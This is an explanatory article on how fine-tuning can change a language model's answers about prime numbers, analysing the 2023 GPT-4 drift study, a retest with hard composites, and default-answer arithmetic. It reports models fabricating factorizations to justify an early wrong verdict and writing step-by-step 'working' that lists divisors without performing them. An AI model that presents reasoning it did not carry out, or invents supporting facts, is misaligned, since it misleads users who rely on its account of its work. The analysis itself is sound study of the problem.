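# Why fine-tuning a language model for other goals can change its arithmetic and its answers about prime numbers

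## How a language model answers a number question, and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece. Fine-tuning is extra training that developers give a model to change how it behaves, for instance to make it warmer, safer or briefer. This training can also unintentionally change how the model answers questions about numbers. The best-known suspected case is OpenAI's GPT-4. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in 2023 that its score on a test made only of prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4% in three months.

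Fine-tuning a language model to be friendlier can change its answers about prime numbers, even though friendliness has no bearing on whether a number is prime. The explanation starts with the fact that a model usually doesn't produce answers about numbers the way a calculator does.

### Tokens, weights and pre-training

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. The model takes in a list of tokens and calculates, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software around the model picks one token (always the most likely one under "greedy decoding"), adds it to the list and runs the model again. The model runs once for each token in the answer.

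How a number splits into tokens depends on the model. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, a study by Google researchers, explain that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-5 cuts a run of digits into threes from the left and puts any one or two remaining digits into a last group. GPT-5 therefore receives 17077 as 170 and 77, while Google's Gemma 3 receives it as five single digits. GPT-5 receives 170770 as 170 and 770, so the token 170 stands for 170 thousand in this number but 17 thousand in 17077. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 added long numbers more accurately when their length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short group at the end.

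The probabilities come from the model's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine what the model computes from its input. Training changes these weights. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly each time to raise the probability of the token that came next. The algorithm does this by lowering the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the model gave it. The "51" after "17 × 3 =" counts in this sum like any other text, so the model learns multiplication only as far as it helps with prediction.

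### Fine-tuning

After pre-training alone, a language model continues text rather than holding a conversation. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an essay on the 2023 result, calls such a model "just a fancy autocomplete". Given the text "Is 17077 prime?", the model may well add a second exam question instead of an answer. It learns to answer questions through fine-tuning, of which there are two main kinds.

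In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by another model. It learns to reproduce the responses by the same next-token prediction as before. When the examples are instructions of many kinds, researchers call this instruction tuning. Gangwar, Bhat and Kani (2025), in *Integrating Arithmetic Learning Improves Mathematical Reasoning in Smaller Models*, used a public collection of this kind with nearly a million examples, ranging from general chat to programming and mathematics.

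Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with scores instead of example answers. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person, a second model trained on people's preferences, or a program that checks whether a mathematical result is right. Training does not directly reward or punish anything that doesn't affect the score.

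Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources needed for either kind of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to chosen tables of weights. For each chosen table W, the correction is the product of two thin tables, B and A, and the model computes with W + BA in place of W. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a correction of rank 8 needs about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

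After fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, the model uses the altered weights for every prompt, including prompts unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. Training on a thousand sympathetic replies makes such replies more likely, but nothing in that training keeps the model's answers about primes from changing unless the developers also include questions about primes or add some other restraint.

### Deciding whether 17077 is prime

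A prime is a whole number greater than 1 whose only divisors are 1 and itself. A whole number greater than 1 with any other divisor is composite. The schoolbook way to tell them apart is trial division, which means dividing the number by one small prime after another and checking whether any division leaves no remainder.

The search can stop early. If a number n is the product of two factors a and b, with a no larger than b, then a × a is at most n, so a is at most the square root of n. The square root of 17077 is about 130.7. A composite 17077 would therefore have a prime factor no larger than 130, and there are 31 primes in that range, from 2 to 127. The divisions run like this:

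- 17077 = 7 × 2439 + 4
- 17077 = 13 × 1313 + 8
- 17077 = 113 × 151 + 14
- 17077 = 127 × 134 + 59

The other 27 divisions also leave a remainder, so 17077 is prime. The nearby number 17063 is not prime, because the thirtieth division, by 113, gives 151 with no remainder. Simple digit checks don't distinguish the two numbers, since both are odd, neither ends in 5, and neither has a digit sum divisible by 3.

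A short computer program that runs these divisions gives the right answer for both numbers every time. A language model that answers in one word instead computes probabilities for "Yes" and "No" without doing any division. Under greedy decoding, it prints the more likely word. Suppose the weights give "Yes" 55% and "No" 45% for 17077. The model then prints "Yes" on every run, which makes the answer look firm. If later training for an unrelated purpose shifts the probabilities slightly, to 48% and 52%, the model prints "No" on every run.

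*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes a chat model that answered a question about a prime number without doing any division. The prompt told the model to reply yes or no first, and to give a factorization if the answer was no. Asked about 10463, which is prime, the model replied "No" and offered 103 × 101, which is 10403. The paper links these false factors to the tokens 104 and 63 appearing together with the word "prime". When the researchers put the same digits in a nonsensical line about a "prime telephone number", 12310463, the model again replied "No" and included 103 among the supposed factors.

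### Recall, written working and tools

A model can reach an answer about a number by one of three routes, and fine-tuning can change which one it takes.

A model can answer a number question at once, with no intermediate text. For a famous prime, it may recall the answer from pre-training. For most five-digit numbers, its answer is closer to a guess, though the computation behind such guesses has some structure. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three by four, with a bare prompt and a limit of ten output tokens. The models got between 25% and 61% exactly right. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, and when its tens digit was wrong, that digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Bolton and colleagues connect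 this with earlier findings by Zhou and colleagues that models represent numbers partly through repeating wave patterns, some of which carry rough size and others remainders. The parity effect was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Knowing a number's approximate size is not enough to tell whether it is prime, since 17063 and 17077 differ by less than 0.1% but only one of them is prime.

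A model can also use written working, which the literature calls "chain of thought". It writes intermediate steps before the answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Written working can raise accuracy a great deal, but it does not guarantee that the model has carried out the procedure. The essay on GPT-4 quotes a response about 19997 in which the model correctly lists the primes to try, from 3 to 139, then states that none of them divides the number and that it is prime, without showing any division. The essay acknowledges that there is no sharp distinction between doing the test and only appearing to do it, because a model might also take the divisors one at a time and assert each result without giving a remainder.

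A model can also make an error at any of the many steps in a long procedure. Bie and colleagues found that when models added long numbers, they often made errors in columns that summed to 9 or 10, just below or at the threshold for a carry. For several models these errors looked roughly independent, so if a sum has n such columns and the chance of an error at each is p, the model gets the sum right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, a model that wrongly found a zero remainder in 1% of its divisions would call 17077 composite about 27% of the time.

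Finally, the model can use a calculator or code. It writes the request, ordinary software computes the result, and the model copies that result into its answer. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often do this for larger calculations, and many current systems also write out their working at length.

The effect of the route is clearest in experiments that keep the model the same and vary only how much room it has to work through the problem. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave eight leading models arithmetic problems on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. They set 500 problems for each operation and forbade calculators and code. The table shows the percentage of problems that three of the models answered exactly right.

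| Model | Working allowed | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | maximal | 98.4 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 8,749 |
| GPT-5 | minimal | 76.6 | 14.2 | 6.6 | 21 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | maximal | 92.4 | 63.6 | 54.0 | 6,921 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | none | 74.6 | 20.2 | 16.4 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | maximal | 91.0 | 42.2 | 48.0 | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | minimal | 82.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 | 101 |

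Kreitner and colleagues could not see how the commercial models produced their answers, so they treat those scores as an upper bound. DeepSeek's model, whose weights are public, shows the same pattern with a smaller gap. These problems are much harder than dividing a five-digit number by 113, and all the models date from 2025, so the low scores don't establish a limit for today's models on a question like the one about 17077.

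Running code prevents most errors on long sums. Bie and colleagues asked models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each. As the numbers grew, every model's accuracy fell well below 100%, except that of Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. That system still made some mistakes, when it ran no code or miscopied the result.

There is less evidence about primes in particular. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark of 18 task types, one of which offers a primality-testing tool and ranges from "Is 17 a prime number?" to "Is 104729 prime?". Six open models without tools averaged 69.4% on the easy tasks and 15.5% on the hard ones, but these averages combine primes with other subjects, from determinants to invented historical dates. One of the six, Llama-3.3-70B, scored 53.0% without tools, and 83.1% with tools on the 15 task types that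 do not chain several calls together.

### Capability and behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do under some prompt, while its behaviour is what it does under the prompt it gets. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* bases its argument on this distinction, and a small experiment in *Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it. A model multiplied three pairs of numbers and got only one product right. For 299 × 89, for example, it gave 26911 instead of 26611. When the prompt also contained a list of the necessary skills and a worked example of multiplication, the same model got all three right. Three problems are far too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a model can get a problem wrong under one prompt and right under another without any change to its weights.

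Instructions about tools have a similar effect. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the average accuracy of one model, Qwen3-14B, fell by 16 percentage points. Fine-tuning can act like such an instruction, but it changes the model's weights, so the user never sees it.

The essay also makes the stronger claim that capabilities come from pre-training, while fine-tuning mostly brings them out or suppresses them. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it is too simple. Gangwar and colleagues fine-tuned small models on about 1.3 million generated arithmetic problems before training them on word problems, and the accuracy of the calculations in the models' solutions rose by 11.7% on average. If fine-tuning can strengthen a skill, it might also weaken one.

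A single accuracy figure cannot show which of these has happened, because it depends on the model, the prompt and the set of questions. For example, a program that answers "No" whenever it is asked whether a number is prime has no ability to test for primality. About 11% of the whole numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are prime, so the program would still score about 89% on numbers drawn at random from that range, but zero on a list of primes from the same range.

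Word problems also make it hard to measure arithmetic on its own. GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school problems that need a few steps of simple arithmetic, marks only the final answer. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) points out that such a mark mixes language, planning and calculation. Gangwar and colleagues give an example in which a model plans every step of a problem about sausages correctly, but writes that 6 + 38 is 42 and ends with 74 instead of 82. When only the final answer counts, this model gets the same mark as one that misunderstood the question.

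To separate what a model can do from what it does, researchers have to keep its weights fixed and vary the prompt, how much working the model can write out, and the mix of questions. If accuracy returns under a different prompt, the model already had the ability, provided that the new prompt didn't supply the answer. If accuracy stays low, the model may have lost the ability, or researchers may not yet have found a prompt that brings it out.

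## The 2023 GPT-4 result, and the view that only the default answer changed

The best-known test of a language model's answers about primes contained only prime numbers when it first appeared, so a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100%. A language model may similarly have a default answer, one it tends to give to a type of question whatever the number in it. On the simplest account of the GPT-4 result, the model's default answer changed from "prime" to "composite" between March and June 2023, while its ability to tell the two apart, which was never good, stayed the same.

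### The test and its revision

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. A snapshot is a dated, fixed version of a commercial model that customers can still query after newer versions appear. The researchers wanted to know whether a service sold under one name keeps behaving the same way as the company updates it. Their tasks included identifying prime numbers, solving programming problems, answering sensitive questions and solving visual puzzles.

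For each primality question, the researchers asked the model whether a number was prime, told it to think step by step, and requested a final "Yes" or "No" in square brackets. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters into the choice of each token, to 0.1. This is close to greedy decoding, so chance played a small part. When they gave an opinion survey twice to each GPT-3.5 snapshot, 2.8% of the March snapshot's answers changed between runs, as did 7.0% of the June snapshot's.

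The changes on primes were far larger than that. The first version of the paper, from July 2023, used 500 primes. GPT-4 identified 488 of them (97.6%) in March and 12 (2.4%) in June, while GPT-3.5 rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. The number 17077 was only one of the 500 primes, though Fortune's report on the study, *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple...* (Confino, 2023), described these figures as the share of times that each model got 17077 right. A model that gives the same wrong answer for 488 different numbers has a general habit, whereas an error on 17077 alone could come from a gap in its knowledge of that number.

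By October 2023 Chen and colleagues had added 500 composites, drawn at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000. On the mixed set, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. Later versions kept the new GPT-4 figures but rounded them. The rounded figures appear in *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, a workshop paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the full study in 2024, as Price (2024) announced in *Journal Article*. Many people still know only the first pair of numbers.

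The revised paper also includes a confusion matrix, which breaks down the answers by whether each number is actually prime. The matrix gives percentages of all 1,000 questions, which the table below converts to counts.

| Snapshot | Primes called prime | Primes called composite | Composites called composite | Composites called prime | No clear answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 488 | 9 | 352 | 147 | 4 | 84.0% |
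| GPT-4, June | 12 | 488 | 499 | 1 | 0 | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 74 | 426 | 422 | 78 | 0 | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 434 | 41 | 328 | 151 | 46 | 76.2% |

The June snapshot of GPT-4 called 987 of the 1,000 numbers composite. Chen and colleagues give this share as 99.7%, but that is an addition error, since 49.9% and 48.8% come to 98.7%. The score for GPT-3.5 in March is also slightly puzzling, because it identified 74 of the 500 primes, or 14.8%, which is twice the 7.4% in the first version. The other three snapshots have the same scores on primes in both versions.

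### Where the 500 primes came from

Chen and colleagues took their primes from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which investigated whether models make false statements only when they lack the right information, or also to support a mistake they have already made. This required questions that models often get wrong, and wrong answers that come with a claim anyone can check.

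Zhang and colleagues used 500 random primes between 1,000 and 20,000 and no composites, so the right answer to every question was "Yes". They chose primes because a model that wrongly calls a prime composite usually goes on to name factors, which a reader can multiply to check. Wrongly calling a composite number prime involves no such specific claim. In one example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 was not prime and gave its factorization as 13 × 745, which equals 9685. When the researchers asked about the factor in a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

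Zhang and colleagues built two more sets of 500 questions on the same principle, one about United States senators and one about chains of flights between cities. Across all three sets, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own false claims when shown them alone, and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) recognized 67%. They call this snowballing, because one early mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. They trace it to the models giving an answer first and then writing an explanation to fit it. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 95.67% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 98.40% of the time.

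Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why such a verdict is likely to be a guess. A transformer, the type of network behind these models, does a limited amount of computation before each token. Drawing on work by Merrill and Sabharwal, they argue that primality testing takes too many steps that depend on earlier ones to fit into that computation, unless some standard conjectures in computer science are false. They add that this holds only for numbers above a certain size. A large model could in principle memorize the 2,094 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, so the theory alone doesn't show that GPT-4 was guessing.

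Testing only primes made sense for studying false factorizations, but it is a poor way to measure whether a model can tell primes from composites, because a model that calls every number prime would get a perfect score.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's retest

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, their response to the first version of the paper. They also ran the missing test on composite numbers, using 500 products of two primes from the same range, 1,000 to 20,000. They excluded every number with a factor below 30 so that a model could not do well by looking at the last digit or adding up the digits. For example, 17063, which is 113 × 151, meets their conditions. Trial division cannot find a factor of any number in the set before reaching 31, the eleventh prime.

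The March snapshot of GPT-4, which had looked excellent on primes, almost always wrongly answered that these hard composites were prime. The June snapshot, which had looked hopeless on primes, almost always correctly answered that they were composite. The two snapshots of GPT-3.5 showed the reverse. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four models were "equally awful" at the task and that the study contained no evidence of a lost capability.

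Narayanan and Kapoor also found that the March model wrote out its reasoning and the June model did not, but they did not consider this an objection to their view. In their reading, most of the March answers resembled the one about 19997, which listed the primes to try without showing any division. If the written reasoning did not test whether the number was prime, the June model could not have lost such a test by leaving the reasoning out.

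One response that Chen and colleagues print in an appendix supports this reading better than any example in the essay. They asked the March GPT-4 about 4323, which is 3 × 11 × 131. The model wrote that 4323 divided by 3 is 1441 "with a remainder", and that 4323 divided by 11 is 393, again with a remainder. Both divisions are exact, and either one proves that 4323 is composite. But the model labelled them the same way as the nearby divisions that did leave remainders, and concluded that 4323 was prime.

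Other responses fit this reading less well. On another run with 19997, the March snapshot gave a decimal quotient for every prime up to 139. Chen and colleagues also checked eight randomly chosen cases by hand and judged the logic mostly sound, with some arithmetic errors. Since 19997 is prime, a real test and an empty routine would both produce a list of failed divisions. Only composites can distinguish the two, and the March model nearly always failed on hard composites.

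The two sides agree on the facts more than one would expect from their headlines. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues report that the June GPT-4 had a strong bias towards "composite", and they cite Narayanan and Kapoor for similar findings.

### The arithmetic of a default answer

Suppose a model answers "prime" for a fraction p of the numbers it sees, whether or not they are prime. It will score p on a set of primes and 1 − p on a set of composites. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two scores:

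(p + (1 − p)) / 2 = 1/2

If a model answers "prime" with probability p regardless of the number, its balanced accuracy is 50% for any p. At p = 0.976, it scores 97.6% on primes and 2.4% on composites, and if p falls to 0.024, those scores are reversed. On a test made only of primes, this change looks like a collapse in accuracy from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The March snapshot of GPT-3.5 behaved almost exactly like this imaginary model, answering "prime" for 14.8% of the primes and 15.6% of the composites. Chen and colleagues noticed that it often wrote "No" first and then worked through the problem, sometimes correctly concluding that the number was prime, but they scored the opening "No" as its answer.

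An average can also hide a large gap between two scores. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a study of yes/no questions in another field, avoids this by reporting the lower of the two accuracies instead of their mean. On that measure, GPT-4 fell from 70.4% to 2.4%, and GPT-3.5 rose from 14.8% to 65.6%.

A small shift in probabilities can reverse a model's answers across a whole test. The log-odds of "prime" are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "prime" to the probability of "composite", so they are positive when "prime" is more likely. Suppose that, over many questions, a model's log-odds follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical question then has a 55% probability of "prime". If the model always gives the more likely answer, it will say "prime" for 97.7% of the questions, because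 zero is two standard deviations below the mean. If further training moves the mean to −0.2, the typical probability falls to 45%, and the model will say "prime" for only 2.3% of the questions.

These numbers are an illustration, and nothing is known about the real log-odds in GPT-4. A temperature of 0.1 would also add a little randomness, so with the same spread the mean would have to move from about 0.42 to −0.42 to give the same percentages. Those means correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 60% and 40%. In either case, a fall in the score from 97.6% to 2.4% does not imply a similarly large change in the model.

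### Kapoor's conjecture about the training data

The illustration doesn't explain what would have moved the mean. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Kapoor guessed that the data OpenAI used for fine-tuning after March might by accident have contained fewer primes and more composites than before. GPT-4 would then have learned "No" as the more likely answer to questions about primality, without ever checking whether a number was prime.

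The mathematics of training makes this a reasonable idea. Suppose a fraction f of the primality questions in the fine-tuning data have the answer "prime", and the model cannot tell which ones. The best it can do is to give "prime" the same probability p every time. Next-token training then minimizes the average penalty

−f ln p − (1 − f) ln(1 − p)

The derivative of this expression is zero when p = f, so training pushes the model's probability towards the proportion of primes in its examples. A model that always gives the likelier answer will call every number prime if that proportion is 55%, and composite if it is 45%. The answers could switch without anyone at the company intending anything about primes or noticing that the mix of examples had changed.

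No direct evidence supports the conjecture, which Kapoor presented as speculation. OpenAI has never disclosed what caused the change. A spokesperson declined Scientific American's request for comment on the study. In a July 20, 2023 update to a blog post, the company wrote only that performance on some tasks might get worse even though most measures had improved. James Zou, a co-author of the study, told Confino that researchers outside the company did not know how the model or its training data had changed.

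Fine-tuning seems able to change a model's habits with numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) compares the numbers that base models, which have had only pre-training, and instruction-tuned versions pick when given a free choice. According to its title, instruction tuning both creates new habits and strengthens existing ones. One measure compares primes with odd composites that are not multiples of 5. For choices up to 30, its median was 1.07 in the base models and 2.10 in the tuned ones. The difference may not reflect a preference for primes, because the only composites in the comparison were 9, 21 and 27, all multiples of 3. A model that avoids multiples of 3 would give almost the same result, so the researchers leave the finding uninterpreted. Choosing a number is also a different task from judging one, so the study supports Kapoor's conjecture only indirectly.

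Alternatively, the June GPT-4 may have leaned towards the word "No" rather than the idea "composite". Because Chen and colleagues always asked whether a number was prime, both leanings would produce the same answers in their data. Asking "Is 17077 composite?" would separate them, since a model that leans towards "composite" would reply "Yes". Language models have leaned towards "No" in other settings. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that Braun found a bias towards "No" in English when testing language models in 2025 on 37,975 variations of survey-style questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish.

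However, GPT-4's answers in 2023 don't seem to show a general lean towards "Yes" or "No". In the two other question sets from Zhang and colleagues, the right answer was always "No", and GPT-4 got fewer than half right in each. It tended to say that nonexistent senators and flights existed, but also to deny that primes were prime. The June snapshot also had a default in a separate counting test, where it mostly answered "one". These results suggest that each type of question has its own default, as Kapoor's conjecture requires.

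### The effect of easy composites

The March snapshot scored 84.0% on the revised test, which is evidence against the claim that GPT-4 was equally bad in both months. A model whose answers didn't depend on the number would score about 50%, and over 1,000 questions the difference is too large to be due to chance.

The explanation probably lies in the composites. There are 16,907 composite numbers from 1,000 to 20,000, and most of them are easy to recognize. The count goes as follows:

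- 11,401 of them (67.4%) are divisible by 2 or 5, which the last digit reveals.
- 13,933 of them (82.4%) are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.
- 906 of them (5.4%) have no factor below 30.

Chen and colleagues drew their composites from the whole range, so about four in five would have had a factor of 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor drew all 500 of theirs from the 906 hardest, which made their test much more demanding. A model could fail it completely while still correctly classifying even numbers above 2 as composite.

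The March snapshot of GPT-4 correctly labeled 70.4% of Chen and colleagues' composites. That is close to the 67.4% expected from checking only the last digit, and the difference could be due to chance in which 500 numbers were chosen. It is well below the 82.4% expected from also checking reliably for multiples of 3. The model seems to have recognized composites with an obvious last digit and called nearly every other number prime. Its answer that 4323, a multiple of 3, is prime is consistent with this. The June snapshot of GPT-3.5 performed similarly, getting 65.6% of composites and 86.8% of primes right.

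This can be put into a formula. Let e be the share of composites that a model recognizes at sight, and let q be the rate at which it answers "prime" for all other numbers. It scores q on primes and e + (1 − e)(1 − q) on composites. The average of the two simplifies to

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + eq/2

With e = 0.674 and the March snapshot's q of 0.976, the formula gives 82.9%, and Chen and colleagues measured 84.0%. If e stays the same and only the default changes, so that q is 0.024, the formula gives 50.8%, and they measured 51.1%.

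The fall from 84% to 51% on the mixed test could also have come from a change in the default answer alone. Recognizing even numbers helps a model only if it would otherwise have called them prime. Once its default is "composite", it gets the even numbers right anyway, so the skill no longer raises its score. Adding composites made the test much fairer, but a drop in balanced accuracy still does not prove that the model lost an ability.

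The few exceptions in the June data are weak evidence that some of the skill survived. The June GPT-4 answered "prime" only 13 times in 1,000 questions, and 12 of those 13 numbers were prime. If it had given these answers at random, a split that favourable to primes would have occurred about once in 600 trials. Thirteen answers are a small sample, and the result shows only that the model could still separate some composites from some primes, perhaps by their last digit.

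The claim that all four models were equally bad thus holds for numbers without small factors, the only composites on which Narayanan and Kapoor tested them. On ordinary numbers, the March GPT-4 would have given many more correct answers than the June version. The formula is reconstructed from totals and could be wrong about how the March model got its correct answers. Chen and colleagues released all the responses, so anyone can check this by sorting the March answers by each number's smallest factor. If the model relied on the last digit, its accuracy should drop sharply between multiples of 5 and multiples of 7. A gradual decline would suggest that the model did divide, but unreliably.

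### How the likelihood of an answer affects accuracy

Research outside the debate about GPT-4 and primes supports the idea that a model gives a likely answer when it has little to base an answer on. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that because language models are trained to predict the next word in internet text, they would be more accurate on common tasks than on rare ones, and more accurate when the prompt and the correct answer are probable text. They expected this even for problems with a fixed rule and a single right answer, where probability should make no difference.

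Decoding a cipher only requires applying a fixed rule, but GPT-4's answers were also influenced by which word sequences are common. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sequence of words, and only 13% of the time when the sequence was improbable.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) restates this result and ties it to a Bayesian analysis of next-word prediction. Bayes' rule describes how to combine an expectation with evidence, and for a number n it can be written in log-odds:

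log-odds of "prime" given n = log-odds of "prime" beforehand + ln [P(n given prime) / P(n given composite)]

The first term on the right is the expectation, which acts as the default answer. The second is the evidence that the model gets from the digits. The last digit of 17078 shows that it isn't prime, so the second term is large and negative and the expectation hardly matters. A model that does no division has almost no evidence to separate 17077 from 17063, so the expectation determines both answers. If fine-tuning changes the expectation a little, the answers for 17077 and 17063 both change while the answer for 17078 stays the same, which is the pattern in the 2023 data.

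Both expectations had some basis. Someone who had ruled out only factors of 2, 3 and 5 for a random number in this range would do better to guess "composite", since only 2,094 of the 5,068 remaining numbers are prime. Someone who had ruled out every prime factor below 30 would do better to guess "prime", since 2,094 of the remaining 3,000 are prime. Narayanan and Kapoor's composites have no prime factors up to 29, so someone who stopped dividing there could not distinguish them from primes.

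The cipher experiment shows that GPT-4's accuracy on a rule-based task could depend heavily on how likely the answer was, but it is still only an analogy. McCoy and colleagues compared probable and improbable sequences of words, whereas "Yes" and "No" are both very common words. They also made the comparison within a single model, so it cannot show that the balance between "Yes" and "No" moved from March to June.

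*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* reports that current instruction-tuned and reasoning models still have extreme leanings toward one answer on its yes/no questions. It also cites research suggesting that calibration can often remove such a leaning, for example by measuring it and subtracting it from the model's log-odds. Calibration would stop a model from calling every number composite, but it would not help the model tell 17063 from 17077, because it adds no information about whether either number is prime.

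### One model with two defaults

Zhang and colleagues' results raise a question that the default-answer view does not settle. Their paper came out in May 2023, before the June snapshot of GPT-4 existed, so they presumably tested the March version. When they asked it directly whether each of the 500 primes was prime, it said no for more than half. When they added "Let's think step by step", its error rate on the same primes fell to 10% or less. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 with the direct question made little difference.

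The March GPT-4 therefore leaned towards "composite" under one prompt and towards "prime" under another, with the same weights. Its answers to the direct question resembled those that the June snapshot later gave even when the prompt asked for steps. Chen and colleagues also found that, on their mixed set, the March snapshot's accuracy rose from 59.6% to 84.0% when the prompt told it to think step by step, while the June snapshot's accuracy stayed at about 51% either way.

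This weakens the case for Kapoor's particular mechanism, but not for the broader view that a default answer changed. The fine-tuning data need not have contained a different mix of primes and composites. If an update merely made GPT-4 answer requests for steps the way it already answered direct questions, the model would have given the same default "No" that it gave to direct questions in March. The June snapshot did reply with a bare "Yes" or "No", averaging 3.9 characters, compared with 638.3 for the March snapshot.

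## The view that the model stopped writing out its working

According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4's score on the primality test fell because the June 2023 snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. If writing out the working had improved the earlier answers, a model that skipped it would score lower even if its arithmetic had not changed.

### Answer length and the gain from asking for steps

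GPT-4's average answer length fell from 638.3 characters in March to 3.9 in June. For example, when asked whether 17077 is prime, the March snapshot checked whether the number was even, found its square root, listed the primes below that root, tested them as divisors and correctly answered "Yes". The June snapshot wrote only "No". GPT-3.5's answers grew about 22% longer over the same months.

Chen and colleagues tested how much writing out steps affected accuracy by asking questions both directly and with a request for steps. They did this for primality and for a second task, counting "happy numbers". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

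| Snapshot | Primality, direct | Primality, steps requested | Happy numbers, direct | Happy numbers, steps requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6 | 84.0 | 27.0 | 83.6 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0 | 51.1 | 32.0 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5 | 49.6 | 32.2 | 30.6 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4 | 76.2 | 27.6 | 48.2 |

The study's text and table differ on two of the gains on primality. For GPT-4 in June, the text reports a loss of 0.1 points, but the table shows a gain of 0.1. For GPT-3.5 in March, the text reports a gain of 6.3 points, but the table shows a loss of 0.9. The table's gains are the ones to use because they match its accuracy figures.

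GPT-3.5's results suggest that writing out the working helps only if it comes before the answer. In March the model tended to write "No" before reasoning, so the steps came too late to change its answer. In June it reasoned first and answered at the end, and asking for steps raised its score by 15.8 points.

GPT-4's gain of 24.4 points in March does not prove that it calculated anything in its steps. A model that recognized composites only by their last digit would score 59.6% if it called about 28% of the remaining numbers prime, and about 83% if it called 97.6% of them prime. The instruction to think step by step could therefore have raised the score just by changing the model's default answer from "composite" to "prime". The happy-number test is better evidence of calculation, because GPT-4 could not have reached its March score on that test by relying on a default answer.

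### Counting happy numbers

A whole number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually produces 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. Every number that isn't happy ends up in a loop that runs 4, 16, 37, 58, 89, 145, 42, 20 and back to 4. The number 17077 isn't happy because it leads to 148, 81, 65, 61 and then 37, which is in the loop.

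Chen and colleagues wrote 500 questions, each asking how many happy numbers lie in a given interval. They chose the size of each interval at random from 6 to 10 and its starting point at random from 500 to 15,000, and they again asked for step-by-step reasoning. They marked an answer correct only if it gave the exact count, which was never more than 4.

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June, while the average length of its answers fell from 2163.5 characters to 10.0. Its final answer changed on 67.6% of the questions. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, and its answers grew more than 60% longer, though it sometimes ran out of room before giving a final answer.

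These results are harder to dismiss as a change of default, because no fixed answer does well on this test. About one in seven whole numbers below 10,000 is happy. If happy numbers were scattered at random at that rate, an interval of k numbers would contain exactly one with probability

k × (1/7) × (6/7)ᵏ⁻¹

This averages about 38% over the sizes from 6 to 10. Happy numbers are not scattered at random, so the true share will differ somewhat, but a model that always answered "1" could not have scored near 83.6%. The March snapshot must have used the particular numbers in each question. It also needed the written steps to do so, since its direct answers were right only 27.0% of the time.

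The June snapshot seems to have had a default answer. It nearly always answered "0" or "1", mostly "1", and its score of 35.2% is close to what it would have got by always answering "1". Chen and colleagues saw the same tendency when they used smaller intervals. The default therefore explains GPT-4's answers in June, but it had to rely on a default because it hadn't written out its working.

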